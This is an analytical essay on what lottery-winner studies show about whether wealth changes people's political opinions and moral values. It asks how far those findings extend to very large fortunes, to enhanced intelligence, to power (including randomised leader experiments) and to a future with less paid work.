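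A change in legal position is the best-supported explanation, since the Argentine squatters' beliefs differed even though their earnings did not. Researchers could have tested this better in Solano, where some court cases were unfinished, by interviewing the remaining families before and after they received their titles. That would have shown whether the same people changed their minds. The Finnish result might also reflect a new relationship with the state, but this is more speculative because the result concerns turnout.

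The claim that age matters rests mainly on the voting records of Cherokee children, and the findings on Swedish children do not support it. The Spanish study is good evidence that shared gains can win votes for incumbents. The idea that they also change people's beliefs is a guess, and the idea that they change people's values is even more speculative.

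## Whether the estimates extend to much larger fortunes

Hardly any of the windfalls in these studies made people as rich as a successful company founder. A Swede who wins $300,000 can pay off a mortgage and retire a few years early, while a founder who sells shares for $300 million can employ hundreds of people or pay for a political campaign. The finding that moral views barely changed comes from people like the Swede, and applying it to the founder means assuming that the effect stays small as the sums grow.

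### How large the prizes were

The 3,362 responses to the Swedish attitude survey break down as follows.

| Prize | Responses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 747 |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | 1,815 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 138 |
| $100,000 to $400,000 | 463 |
| $400,000 to $1 million | 191 |
| Over $1 million | 8 |

The prizes above $100,000 account for 99 per cent of the variation in prize size because variation depends on squared distances from the average. A prize $450,000 above the average of its group adds about 127 times as much to the variation as one $40,000 above it. The survey is therefore informative about prizes between $100,000 and $1 million, but provides very little evidence about larger ones.

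Lump sums in the Triss lottery stopped at about $700,000, but the monthly prizes could be worth more. The best possible result was $7,000 a month for 50 years, or $84,000 a year. At 2 per cent interest, its value today is:

$84,000 × (1 − 1.02⁻⁵⁰) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $2.6 million

Seven of the eight prizes above $1 million were paid monthly. Someone who receives $84,000 a year for life in effect has a good salary without working and may never need a job, but they can't immediately spend $2.6 million on a company.

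Some American winners received far more. About 1 per cent of the 90,731 winners whom Golosov and colleagues studied, or about 900 people, had won more than roughly $2.8 million before tax. But the study used tax records, which don't contain winners' opinions. In the American attitude survey by Doherty and colleagues, prizes averaged about $90,000 a year for 20 years, and the largest was about $755,000 a year.

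### Scaling up the Swedish results

In the Swedish survey, winning $100,000 moved opinions on capital taxes by 0.044 SD. If each additional $100,000 had the same effect, $1 million would move them by 0.44 SD and $10 million by 4.4 SD.

The last figure, a shift of 4.4 SD, is impossible. The index adds up four questions scored from 1 to 5, so it runs from 4 to 20, and someone who starts in the middle can move by at most 8 points. Suppose the answers to each question have an SD of one point. Even if the four answers were unrelated, the index would have an SD of 2 points, and it would be larger if people who dislike one tax tend to dislike the others. A shift of 4.4 SD would then be at least 8.8 points. The effect must level off somewhere, if only because the index has a limited range.

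Brännlund and colleagues calculated that it would take a prize of $2.3 million to give the average left-wing supporter the tax opinions of the average right-wing supporter, or $880,000 if the money were still unspent. They warned that this extrapolation assumes the effect stays linear beyond the prizes they observed.

The Swedish data cannot show where the levelling off begins. Consider a curve that starts at almost the same slope but never exceeds 1 SD, roughly the gap between left-wing and right-wing supporters:

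effect = 1 − e^(−0.044 × prize in units of $100,000)

The table compares this invented curve with the straight line. The last column scales up the 95 per cent interval for the moral values estimate, which was 0.005 SD per $100,000 with a standard error of 0.015.

| Prize | Capital taxes, straight line (SD) | Capital taxes, levelling off (SD) | Moral values, 95% interval (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.044 | 0.043 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
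| $500,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| $1 million | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| $10 million | 4.4 | 0.99 | −2.4 to 3.4 |

The two predictions about taxes differ by only 0.02 SD at $500,000, and the survey's standard error for a prize of that size is about 0.08. Both predictions fit the data, but at $10 million one is more than four times as large as the other.

The null result on moral views has a different problem, which is that it becomes less precise as the prize grows. For a prize of $100,000, the interval rules out all but tiny changes. For $1 million, at the upper end of the interval, the average winner would have more self-serving moral views than about 63 per cent of people who had won nothing. For $10 million, the interval rules out almost no possible change in a person's moral views.

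Even these wide intervals depend on the assumption that effects change linearly with wealth. If moral views did not change until a fortune reached $5 million and then shifted by a full standard deviation, nobody in the Swedish survey would have won enough to show the shift.

Founders and heirs also differ from the Swedish winners because they usually still have their money. When Brännlund and colleagues adjusted for the money that winners had probably spent, the moral estimate rose to 0.049 SD for each remaining $100,000, with a standard error of 0.033. This estimate is not statistically significant, and it depends on their rough assumption that winners spend 5 per cent of a prize each year. But for $1 million that a winner still has, the scaled-up confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.14 SD, so the evidence that morals stay stable is much weaker for people who are currently rich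 than for people who once won some money.

### Do larger prizes have different effects?

The researchers checked whether the effect changes with prize size. The capital-tax effect fell to 0.032 SD per $100,000 when they excluded prizes above about $580,000. In their 2023 draft, they took this as a hint that each dollar matters more in a large prize. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and they left the remark out of the 2024 version.

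The check also shows that the results depend on a small number of people. Removing about 95 respondents, or 3 per cent of the sample, raised the standard error for capital taxes from 0.016 to 0.023. For moral values, the estimate became 0.018 and the standard error rose from 0.015 to 0.027, making the interval nearly twice as wide.

Brännlund and colleagues also sorted prizes into six bands, the highest starting at $500,000, and found nothing to contradict a straight line for capital taxes. For voting, they added the square of the prize to their equation, which lets the line bend, and again found no clear sign of a curve. These checks support the straight line only within the range of the prizes, and the pattern could change for larger fortunes.

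In the American survey, the effect per dollar seemed to shrink as prizes grew. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because at the rate estimated for the smaller, shared prizes, winning $10 million would raise support for abolishing the estate tax by 230 percentage points, and support can't rise by more than 100.

Earnings also fall less per dollar won when the prize is larger. Golosov and colleagues found that households winning between $30,000 and $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for each $100 won, while those winning over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. The simplest explanation is that earnings can't fall below zero. A household that earns $50,000 and wins $10 million can cut its yearly earnings by at most 50 cents per $100 won, even if everyone in it stops working.

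The person may still be changing under either kind of flattening. A winner who already calls the wealth tax a "very bad proposal" can't express a stronger objection on the questionnaire, but with another $50 million he might start paying people to campaign against it.

The effects may be stronger among people who already have more. Swedish winners with above-median incomes before the draw moved to the right politically by 0.044 SD per $100,000 won, while those with lower incomes moved slightly to the left (−0.013), a significant difference (p = 0.009). Moral views showed a similar pattern (0.023 and −0.018, p = 0.036). These were among 35 planned comparisons, so chance may explain them, and people with above-median Swedish incomes are mostly far less wealthy than people with large fortunes. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the effect of money fades as people get richer.

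### What a fortune changes besides spending

A large enough fortune puts its owner in situations that a modest prize never creates. At 2 per cent interest, $100,000 yields $2,000 a year indefinitely, which pays for a holiday. $2 million yields $40,000 a year, enough for many people to live on without working. $100 million yields $2 million a year, enough to pay more than 30 people $60,000 each.

A teacher who gives up work loses the colleagues who argued with her and the pupils whose problems she heard about every day. If her new friends are all rich, she will hear different opinions about what is normal and what people deserve. Most Swedish winners kept their jobs and stayed in their neighbourhoods, so their outlook may have stayed stable partly because they still spent time with the same people.

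A rich person hears less criticism when the people around him depend on his money. Suppose a man's driver, lawyer and younger brother all live on his money. He often keeps the driver waiting until midnight, but nobody complains, so he still thinks of himself as considerate. He may value consideration as much as ever but no longer be able to find out that he lacks it. If he later decides that other people's evenings don't matter, his values have changed. An observer would find it hard to tell these two cases apart, and a questionnaire about fare-dodging would detect neither.

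Political influence also changes the incentives. Someone who can help to block a law has more to lose by holding high-minded opinions than an ordinary voter, who risks almost nothing. Sweden's old wealth tax took 1.5 per cent of wealth above a threshold, which would cost the owner of $100 million nearly $1.5 million a year. That gives the owner a stronger motive to believe that the tax is unjust.

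More money could also make it easier to behave well. The rich Dutch households that returned misdelivered letters so reliably had an average wealth greater than almost any Swedish prize. Nobody has yet measured which of these influences prevails at $10 million or $100 million, so both the direction and the size of any change are uncertain.

### Jackpots, heirs and founders

There are many stories about people with very large fortunes, but it is hard to know how typical they are, partly because multimillionaires who live quietly have good reasons to avoid publicity. Suppose 1,000 people win huge jackpots and 20 of them ruin their lives. If newspapers report all 20 of those cases and ten happy ones, two-thirds of the winners readers hear about will have ruined their lives, although the true share is 2 per cent.

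Jackpot winners would still make the best test, because they are chosen by chance. Researchers could compare people who won $3 million with people who won $50 million in the same lottery and ask both groups the Swedish questions. It would be difficult to find enough winners and persuade them to answer.

Heirs are a more ambiguous case. If a woman inherits a shipping company and votes like her father, the money may have changed her, or she may have picked up his views growing up. She probably also knew the money was coming. Economists have used inheritances to study how much people work, but Golosov and colleagues point out that the responses are hard to interpret, partly because they depend on whether people expected the money. Comparing heirs before and after a parent's death would not fully solve the problem, since the death also brings grief and new responsibilities.

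Self-selection is the main obstacle to using founders as evidence. People who start companies and keep them through years of growth may have been unusually ambitious or indifferent to criticism from the start. By the time they are rich, they have also spent years giving orders, so any change in them might come from the job rather than the wealth. A fairer comparison would be with founders whose equally promising companies failed through bad luck, but luck is hard to identify afterward.

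The most systematic evidence on very wealthy people's opinions is a 2011 survey in the Chicago area by the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, a summary of the study by the think tank Demos, gives the respondents' average wealth as $14 million. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that 17 per cent of them thought the government should redistribute wealth to reduce inequality, compared with 53 per cent of the general public. They also generally opposed regulating Wall Street firms and big corporations, while the public favoured it. The views of those with $40 million or more were even further from the public's.

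They were politically active too. Two-thirds had given money in the most recent presidential election, $4,633 on average, and more than a fifth had helped collect donations from other wealthy people, according to another article on The Society Pages. A Swedish winner with $100,000 could afford a donation of that size, but a modest prize doesn't bring connections to many other donors.

The survey cannot show whether wealth produced these opinions. In *The 1% aren't like the rest of us*, Page and Bartels (2013) acknowledge that they interviewed relatively few people, all from one metropolitan area, and that researchers still need to understand how the wealthy formed their preferences.

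A rough calculation shows that the Swedish lottery results can't settle the question either. If opinions on redistribution follow a bell curve, the gap between 53 per cent support among the public and 17 per cent among the Chicago millionaires is a shift of about 1 SD in the average. Spread evenly over $14 million, that is only about 0.007 SD per $100,000. The Swedish estimate for support for reducing income differences had a standard error of 0.017, too large to distinguish an effect of 0.007 from zero. The Swedish results would therefore look much the same whether wealth accounted for the entire gap or none of it.

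## Whether evidence about money carries over to intelligence and power

Money is only one way of being able to do more. People who hope to raise human intelligence, or who wonder whom to trust with great power, might look to lottery winners for reassurance. The argument would go like this:

- A windfall gives people more options.
- Winners' values mostly stay the same.
- Much greater intelligence or power would also give people more options.
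- People who became much more intelligent or powerful would therefore mostly keep their values.

The evidence about lottery winners is good for modest prizes but limited for large ones. Like money, greater intelligence or power lets a person do more. But evidence that values stay stable after a win carries over to intelligence and power only if new options affect values in the same way, whatever kind they are and whatever else changes at the same time. A lottery win leaves most of a person's life in place, which may help keep their values steady.

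### What a lottery win leaves in place

Lottery winners mostly buy things that are already for sale, such as a bigger house or a long holiday. Plenty of other people have had these things, so there are settled opinions about whether they are decent things to want. A very intelligent person could invent things that nobody has an opinion about yet, and a powerful person could get things that are not for sale, such as a change in the law or a rival's dismissal.

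Winners also think in the same way as before, whereas a gain in intelligence would change the faculty that people use to judge their own values. *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, which would make self-deception harder in Östling's theory of self-serving morals. The driver in the earlier example lowered his wrongness score for speeding from 5 to 3. If fooling himself took twice the effort, he would lower it only to 4. But a clever driver may also be better at finding excuses, and if fooling himself took half the effort, he would lower it to 1.

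Nobody has measured which of these happens. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), accepts in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that even very smart people can deceive themselves. He thinks self-deception is harder for them when they understand a danger well enough for it to feel close and concrete.

Lottery winners also remain bound by the law. A Swede who wins $300,000 still gets fined for speeding, but a head of government may appoint the people who enforce the rules. Most winners keep their jobs and neighbours, but someone far cleverer than everyone around them could keep the same neighbours and stop taking their criticism seriously.

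Finally, Swedish lottery winners gradually spend their prizes, and their opposition to the wealth tax seems to fade as the money goes. People don't use up intelligence by thinking, and power can grow with use, as when an official appoints allies who then help him reach a higher office. An effect that wears off in lottery winners might therefore last, or build up, in people who gain intelligence or power.

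Lottery winners are a better comparison for people who gain intelligence or power when the gain leaves most of ordinary life in place, and that depends on its size and kind. A woman who gained 15 IQ points at the age of 40 would still have her husband, her job and the same laws to obey, so the comparison is fairly good. It is poor for a man who has just taken control of an army, because much less of his ordinary life would stay the same.

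Evidence about money may not apply at all to reprogenetics, or influencing the genes of future children, which Benson-Tilsen considers the most feasible form of enhancement. A child born with unusual intelligence has no earlier self whose values could be compared with the child's later ones. Parents would want to know whether such a child will grow up to share the values of the people around them, and they can't learn that from a study of adults who won money in middle age.

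### The opposite prediction

The Swedish lottery winners changed their minds about a tax that would cost them money, and hardly at all about anything else. Their values may have been stable, but the results also fit a much less comforting explanation, which is that people's opinions follow their personal interests and a modest prize affects few of those interests.

Suppose the wealth tax was the only one of the 21 proposals in the questionnaire on which $100,000 had any effect, moving opinion by 0.057 SD. The average effect across all 21 would then be less than 0.003 SD. Someone no more selfish than the lottery winner, but with as large a stake in every proposal as the winner has in the wealth tax, would move by 0.057 SD on each, or 21 times as much in total.

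Great power or intelligence gives people a stake in almost everything. A president has a personal interest in what newspapers may print, when elections take place and which decisions a court can overturn. People with enhanced intelligence would have an interest in who else gets enhanced, and perhaps in whether cleverer people should have more say in government.

This argument also has a gap, because it concerns opinions about policy, and the Swedish survey found no sign that winners adjusted their morals as well. But some writers think morality itself depends on people having roughly equal power. A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *why does power corrupt* describes morality as a system for settling conflicts between people of about equal strength. Someone much stronger has less need to compromise. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a similar "pessimistic thought", that human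 friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power.

Lottery wins can't test the idea that kindness depends on needing other people, because a winner with an extra $300,000 still needs the goodwill of doctors, plumbers and neighbours. But the idea seems too sweeping, since many people are kind to those who can do nothing for them. Rich Dutch households, for example, forwarded a letter that a stranger had written to his grandson.

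Dai raises a similar worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, starting from how machine-learning systems fail. They often go wrong in situations unlike those they learned from, a problem called distributional shift, and Dai sees no reason to think that human values are exempt. A Swedish lottery winner's new life is fairly familiar, since millions of people live at least as comfortably, but nobody has ever had an intelligence far above the human range.

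### What a small test can show

If winning $100,000 had greatly changed the morals of ordinary Swedes, it would be hard to believe that far greater intelligence or power would leave anyone's values unchanged. Their morals in fact hardly changed, but that is much weaker evidence that values would stay stable after a much larger gain in intelligence or power.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose someone considers three possibilities equally likely: even a small gain in capability changes human values, only a large gain does, or no gain does. They should put the chance that a large gain changes people's values at two in three. They then run a perfect test of whether a small gain changes them.

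| Result of the small test | Possibilities left | Chance that a large gain changes values |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | Fragile, moderately tough, very tough | 67% |
| Values stay the same | Moderately tough, very tough | 50% |
| Values change | Fragile | 100% |

Finding stable values lowers the figure by 17 points, while finding unstable ones would have raised it by 33. Different starting odds would change these numbers, but a small test could never rule out a breakdown that only a large gain would cause. The test was still worth running, because comparing winners with non-winners has made it look unlikely that almost any sudden freedom unsettles people's values.

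### Hopes and fears about enhanced humans

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for making alignment researchers smarter. Their case does not depend on values staying stable however great the pressure. They argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and would only need to become clever enough to work out how to make AI safe. They call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab, but expect problems of trust and coordination to be tractable if the people start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", become smarter slowly and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

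Slow enhancement and good institutions would preserve much of what a lottery winner keeps, including time to adjust, colleagues who can object and rules that still apply. Choosing altruistic people is less reliable, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gives. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people may have evolved to start revolutions believing they are morally superior to the corrupt rulers, and then to become corrupt themselves. They are sincere at the start, so an interviewer would have no lie to detect. In the comments under *why does power corrupt*, he adds that the temptation can be resisted, but that he would praise "the framer of a functioning constitution above the wisest king".

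In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen tried to argue against his own work by listing the reasons he could think of why amplifying human intelligence might make AI more likely to kill everyone. He doesn't believe many of them as stated, though some give him pause. He defines strong amplification as a gain of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points.

One of the listed risks is that people will become more capable without becoming wiser. Developers can most easily raise what they can measure, and IQ is easier to measure than judgement. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control, even though the child's values are the same either way. If wisdom lags behind, people may do great harm because they still want the same things and can now get them.

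He also lists ways society might lose influence over enhanced people. Others would find it harder to persuade them, give them suitable company, notice when they were lying and punish them. A close community of such people might rarely challenge its own members. The first people to use the technology might be unusually reckless, because they had ignored reasons for caution, and persecution could make them antisocial. A lottery avoids the problem of reckless volunteers because it picks winners at random from among the players.

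Despite all this, Benson-Tilsen favours amplification. His shortest argument is a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would protect them from dangerous AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. He also wants wide access to the technology. If only a few people had it, they might escape society's control or start to behave badly because they had it. Wide access would also make the majority better at restraining the few.

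That safeguard would be weakest at the beginning. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in a comment that uptake would be slow at first and that the children would need time to grow up, so for years there would be few enhanced people and many ordinary people trying to keep up with them.

Some critics on online forums are far more pessimistic. One holds that almost every human mind contains sadism and a desire for power, that enhancement would multiply both, and that the outcome could be worse than extinction. This critic would want developers to greatly increase empathy and reduce sadism in every enhanced child, but doubts that parents would agree. Another argues that humans already treat one another so badly that institutions must improve before enhancement begins.

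A forum reply to the claim about sadism is that people don't seem to become crueller as they get smarter and gain options. The lottery studies modestly support this, since winners did not become noticeably less trusting or more self-serving in their moral views. But the critics can be right even if nobody becomes crueller, because power increases the harm a cruel person can do. A man who enjoys humiliating waiters could ruin thousands of lives if he ran a prison service, without any change in his character.

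### Does power change people or attract the wrong ones?

In *Does power corrupt?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra separates two ideas that people often confuse. Power may make good people worse, or bad people may want it most. Her example of the second is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was jailed for fraud. Cotra thinks he was much the same person before, during and after his time as a billionaire.

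If power corrupts, a good person should avoid it, but if corrupt people seek power, a good person should try to get some to make up for them. Cotra suspects that corrupt people seeking power is the more robust pattern, though she also describes ways power might do damage. Flatterers distort what a powerful person hears, a comfortable life becomes hard to give up, and gaining power may require harmful acts.

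A reader replying to Cotra's post points out that even if power never changes anyone, there is reason for caution, because bad people are more likely to gain power and people don't know themselves perfectly. Suppose 1,000 people all believe they would use power well, and 900 of them are right. Fifty of the 1,000 gain power, and those who would misuse it are five times as likely to succeed. About 32 of the fifty will then use their power well and 18 won't. Someone who was 90 per cent confident in their own goodness should therefore be only 64 per cent confident after gaining power.

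Another reader suggests that people who gain influence for a good cause can always tell themselves to save it for a more important moment. They may sincerely hold the same values for decades and never act on them, a failure that could look like perfect stability.

Bad people may not have an advantage in gaining power. Dorf (2016), in *Avoiding the Perils of Power*, describes the psychologist Dacher Keltner's evidence that megalomaniacs and sociopaths are less likely to gain power in a variety of settings than people who care about others. Groups prefer to give power to someone who will use it for the common good. Dorf admits that counterexamples are easy to think of. But if Keltner is right and powerful people still behave worse than others, power itself probably causes some of the bad behavior.

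There may be no general answer. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post notes that Silicon Valley gives power to a different sort of person than democratic elections or Chinese party politics would. Observing people who already have power can't settle the question either, because their character, like a founder's, may have helped them gain it.

### Experiments that hand out power at random

A few researchers have assigned power at random, as lotteries assign money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly made some Swiss business students leaders, with complete control over how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made one decision. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that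 the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60.

Bendahan and colleagues counted leaders as having more power if they had three followers instead of one, or if they had a fourth option that gave them 150 more points and left their followers with 180 fewer in total. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose to profit at the followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
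|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted 15 rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. About 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and after ten rounds they gained the fourth option.

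Of the leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 81 per cent broke the standard they had endorsed by choosing it at least once after gaining power. Even among leaders whose power stayed the same, 53 per cent chose it at least once.

Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a model, which in simplified form is:

leader's satisfaction = money received − c × distance beyond the accepted norm

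Here c is the discomfort of breaking the norm, and they assume it falls as power grows. If so, power changes something close to a person's values, because the same wrong bothers the person less.

Leaders could also have made many of the same choices without becoming less scrupulous or caring less about other people. When a leader takes 50 extra points, a single follower loses 60, but three followers lose only 20 each. A leader who takes extra points only if she gains more than any one person loses would refuse with one follower, because 50 is less than 60, and accept with three, because 50 is more than 20. Another leader might feel guilt worth 100 points whenever he breaks the norm, however badly he breaks it. He would turn down a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150.

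The timing of the change fits the temptation explanation quite well. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 per cent at first and 25 per cent with more followers, a rise that could be due to chance. It reached 39 per cent once the more profitable option appeared. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent. Researchers could distinguish temptation from a change of values by asking leaders again at the end what a responsible leader should do.

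One result suggests that trustworthy people may be hard to pick in advance. Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved less selfishly at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power. The effect was also stronger in leaders with more testosterone. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, found no link between testosterone and how much people shared in a similar game. That study did not give some participants more power than others, so it is only indirect evidence against the hormone result.

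These findings don't contradict the Swedish lottery survey. The students chose whether to hurt someone in the room for money, while the lottery winners gave opinions on fare-dodging and drunk driving. A lottery prize also doesn't give the winner control over anyone else's pay. The experiments suggest that control over others quickly changes what people do, but they were too short to show how years in charge would affect people's beliefs.

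### When more power is worth less

Someone who expects their values to drift can still ask whether the extra power would be worth it. In *Don't go bankrupt, don't go rogue*, Nathan Young offers a toy model of this trade. Young takes power to mean being able to change things without needing other people's permission, so a billion dollars that someone can spend freely may be more power than ten billion that a committee has to approve. The value of a change, judged by the goals a person has now, is roughly:

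value = power × degree to which it serves the present goals

A person's present position counts as 1 × 1 = 1. In one of Young's cases, the person gains four times as much power but ends up working 25 per cent against their former goals:

4 × (−0.25) = −1

Suppose a member of parliament who has spent her career protecting tenants becomes housing minister, with four times the influence. She comes to see things the landlords' way, to the same extent as in Young's example, and now does tenants as much harm as she used to do them good. They would have been better off if she had lost her seat and kept protecting them with an eighth of her old influence. If the good she used to do counts as 1, she would then have done 0.125 instead of −1.

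The formula also shows why small drifts matter more when someone has more power. A minister with a hundred times her earlier influence would do as much for tenants as before if she served her old goals at a rate of only 1 per cent. If she worked against those goals at the same rate, she would do as much harm as she once did good. It might be very hard to tell which she was doing by talking to her.

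Because the model uses a person's present goals as its only standard, a real moral improvement would count as a loss. Young recognises this and says that new priorities, such as those that come with having children, may be good. The model also provides no way to predict how much drift a given amount of power will cause. Lottery studies provide an estimate only for the mildest of Young's cases, in which someone gains a little power and uses nearly all of it for the goals they already had.

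### Lottery winners and a future with less work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses studies of lottery winners to consider another large change, in which AI makes paid work less necessary or harder to find. It also reviews studies of retirees, unemployed people, financially dependent spouses and citizens of Gulf states with guaranteed public jobs. The paper is about wellbeing, but its use of lottery winners also assumes that people would value the same things in very different circumstances.

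Drawing partly on surveys described earlier, Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. They take this as evidence that work gives people more than a wage, and argue that a universal basic income would not be enough to replace work.

The range of 85 to 89 per cent is less reliable than it looks, because few winners replied to one of the American surveys, by Arvey and colleagues. Winners can also choose whether to keep their jobs, unlike people whose jobs have disappeared, a difference that Chan and colleagues strongly emphasize. People who retire voluntarily tend to do well, while those who lose their jobs or are forced to retire often suffer.

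Other people's expectations also affect how people feel about not working. In a German study, unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had reached an age at which nobody expected them to have a job. Lottery winners who keep working live in a society where most working-age adults have jobs, and they might feel differently about working if almost nobody did.

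Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably the most serious limitation of their review. The studies come mostly from modern post-industrial societies, whose attitudes to work may not last. Chan and colleagues also say that no group they examined is a direct analogue of any particular future. They left out basic income experiments because recipients generally still need to work.

They expect the evidence to be most useful if change comes soon or affects only some people, because most of society would still hold today's attitudes. The same probably goes for enhanced intelligence. A few enhanced people would grow up among ordinary people's expectations, as lottery winners live among their old neighbours, but a whole enhanced generation could form its own expectations.
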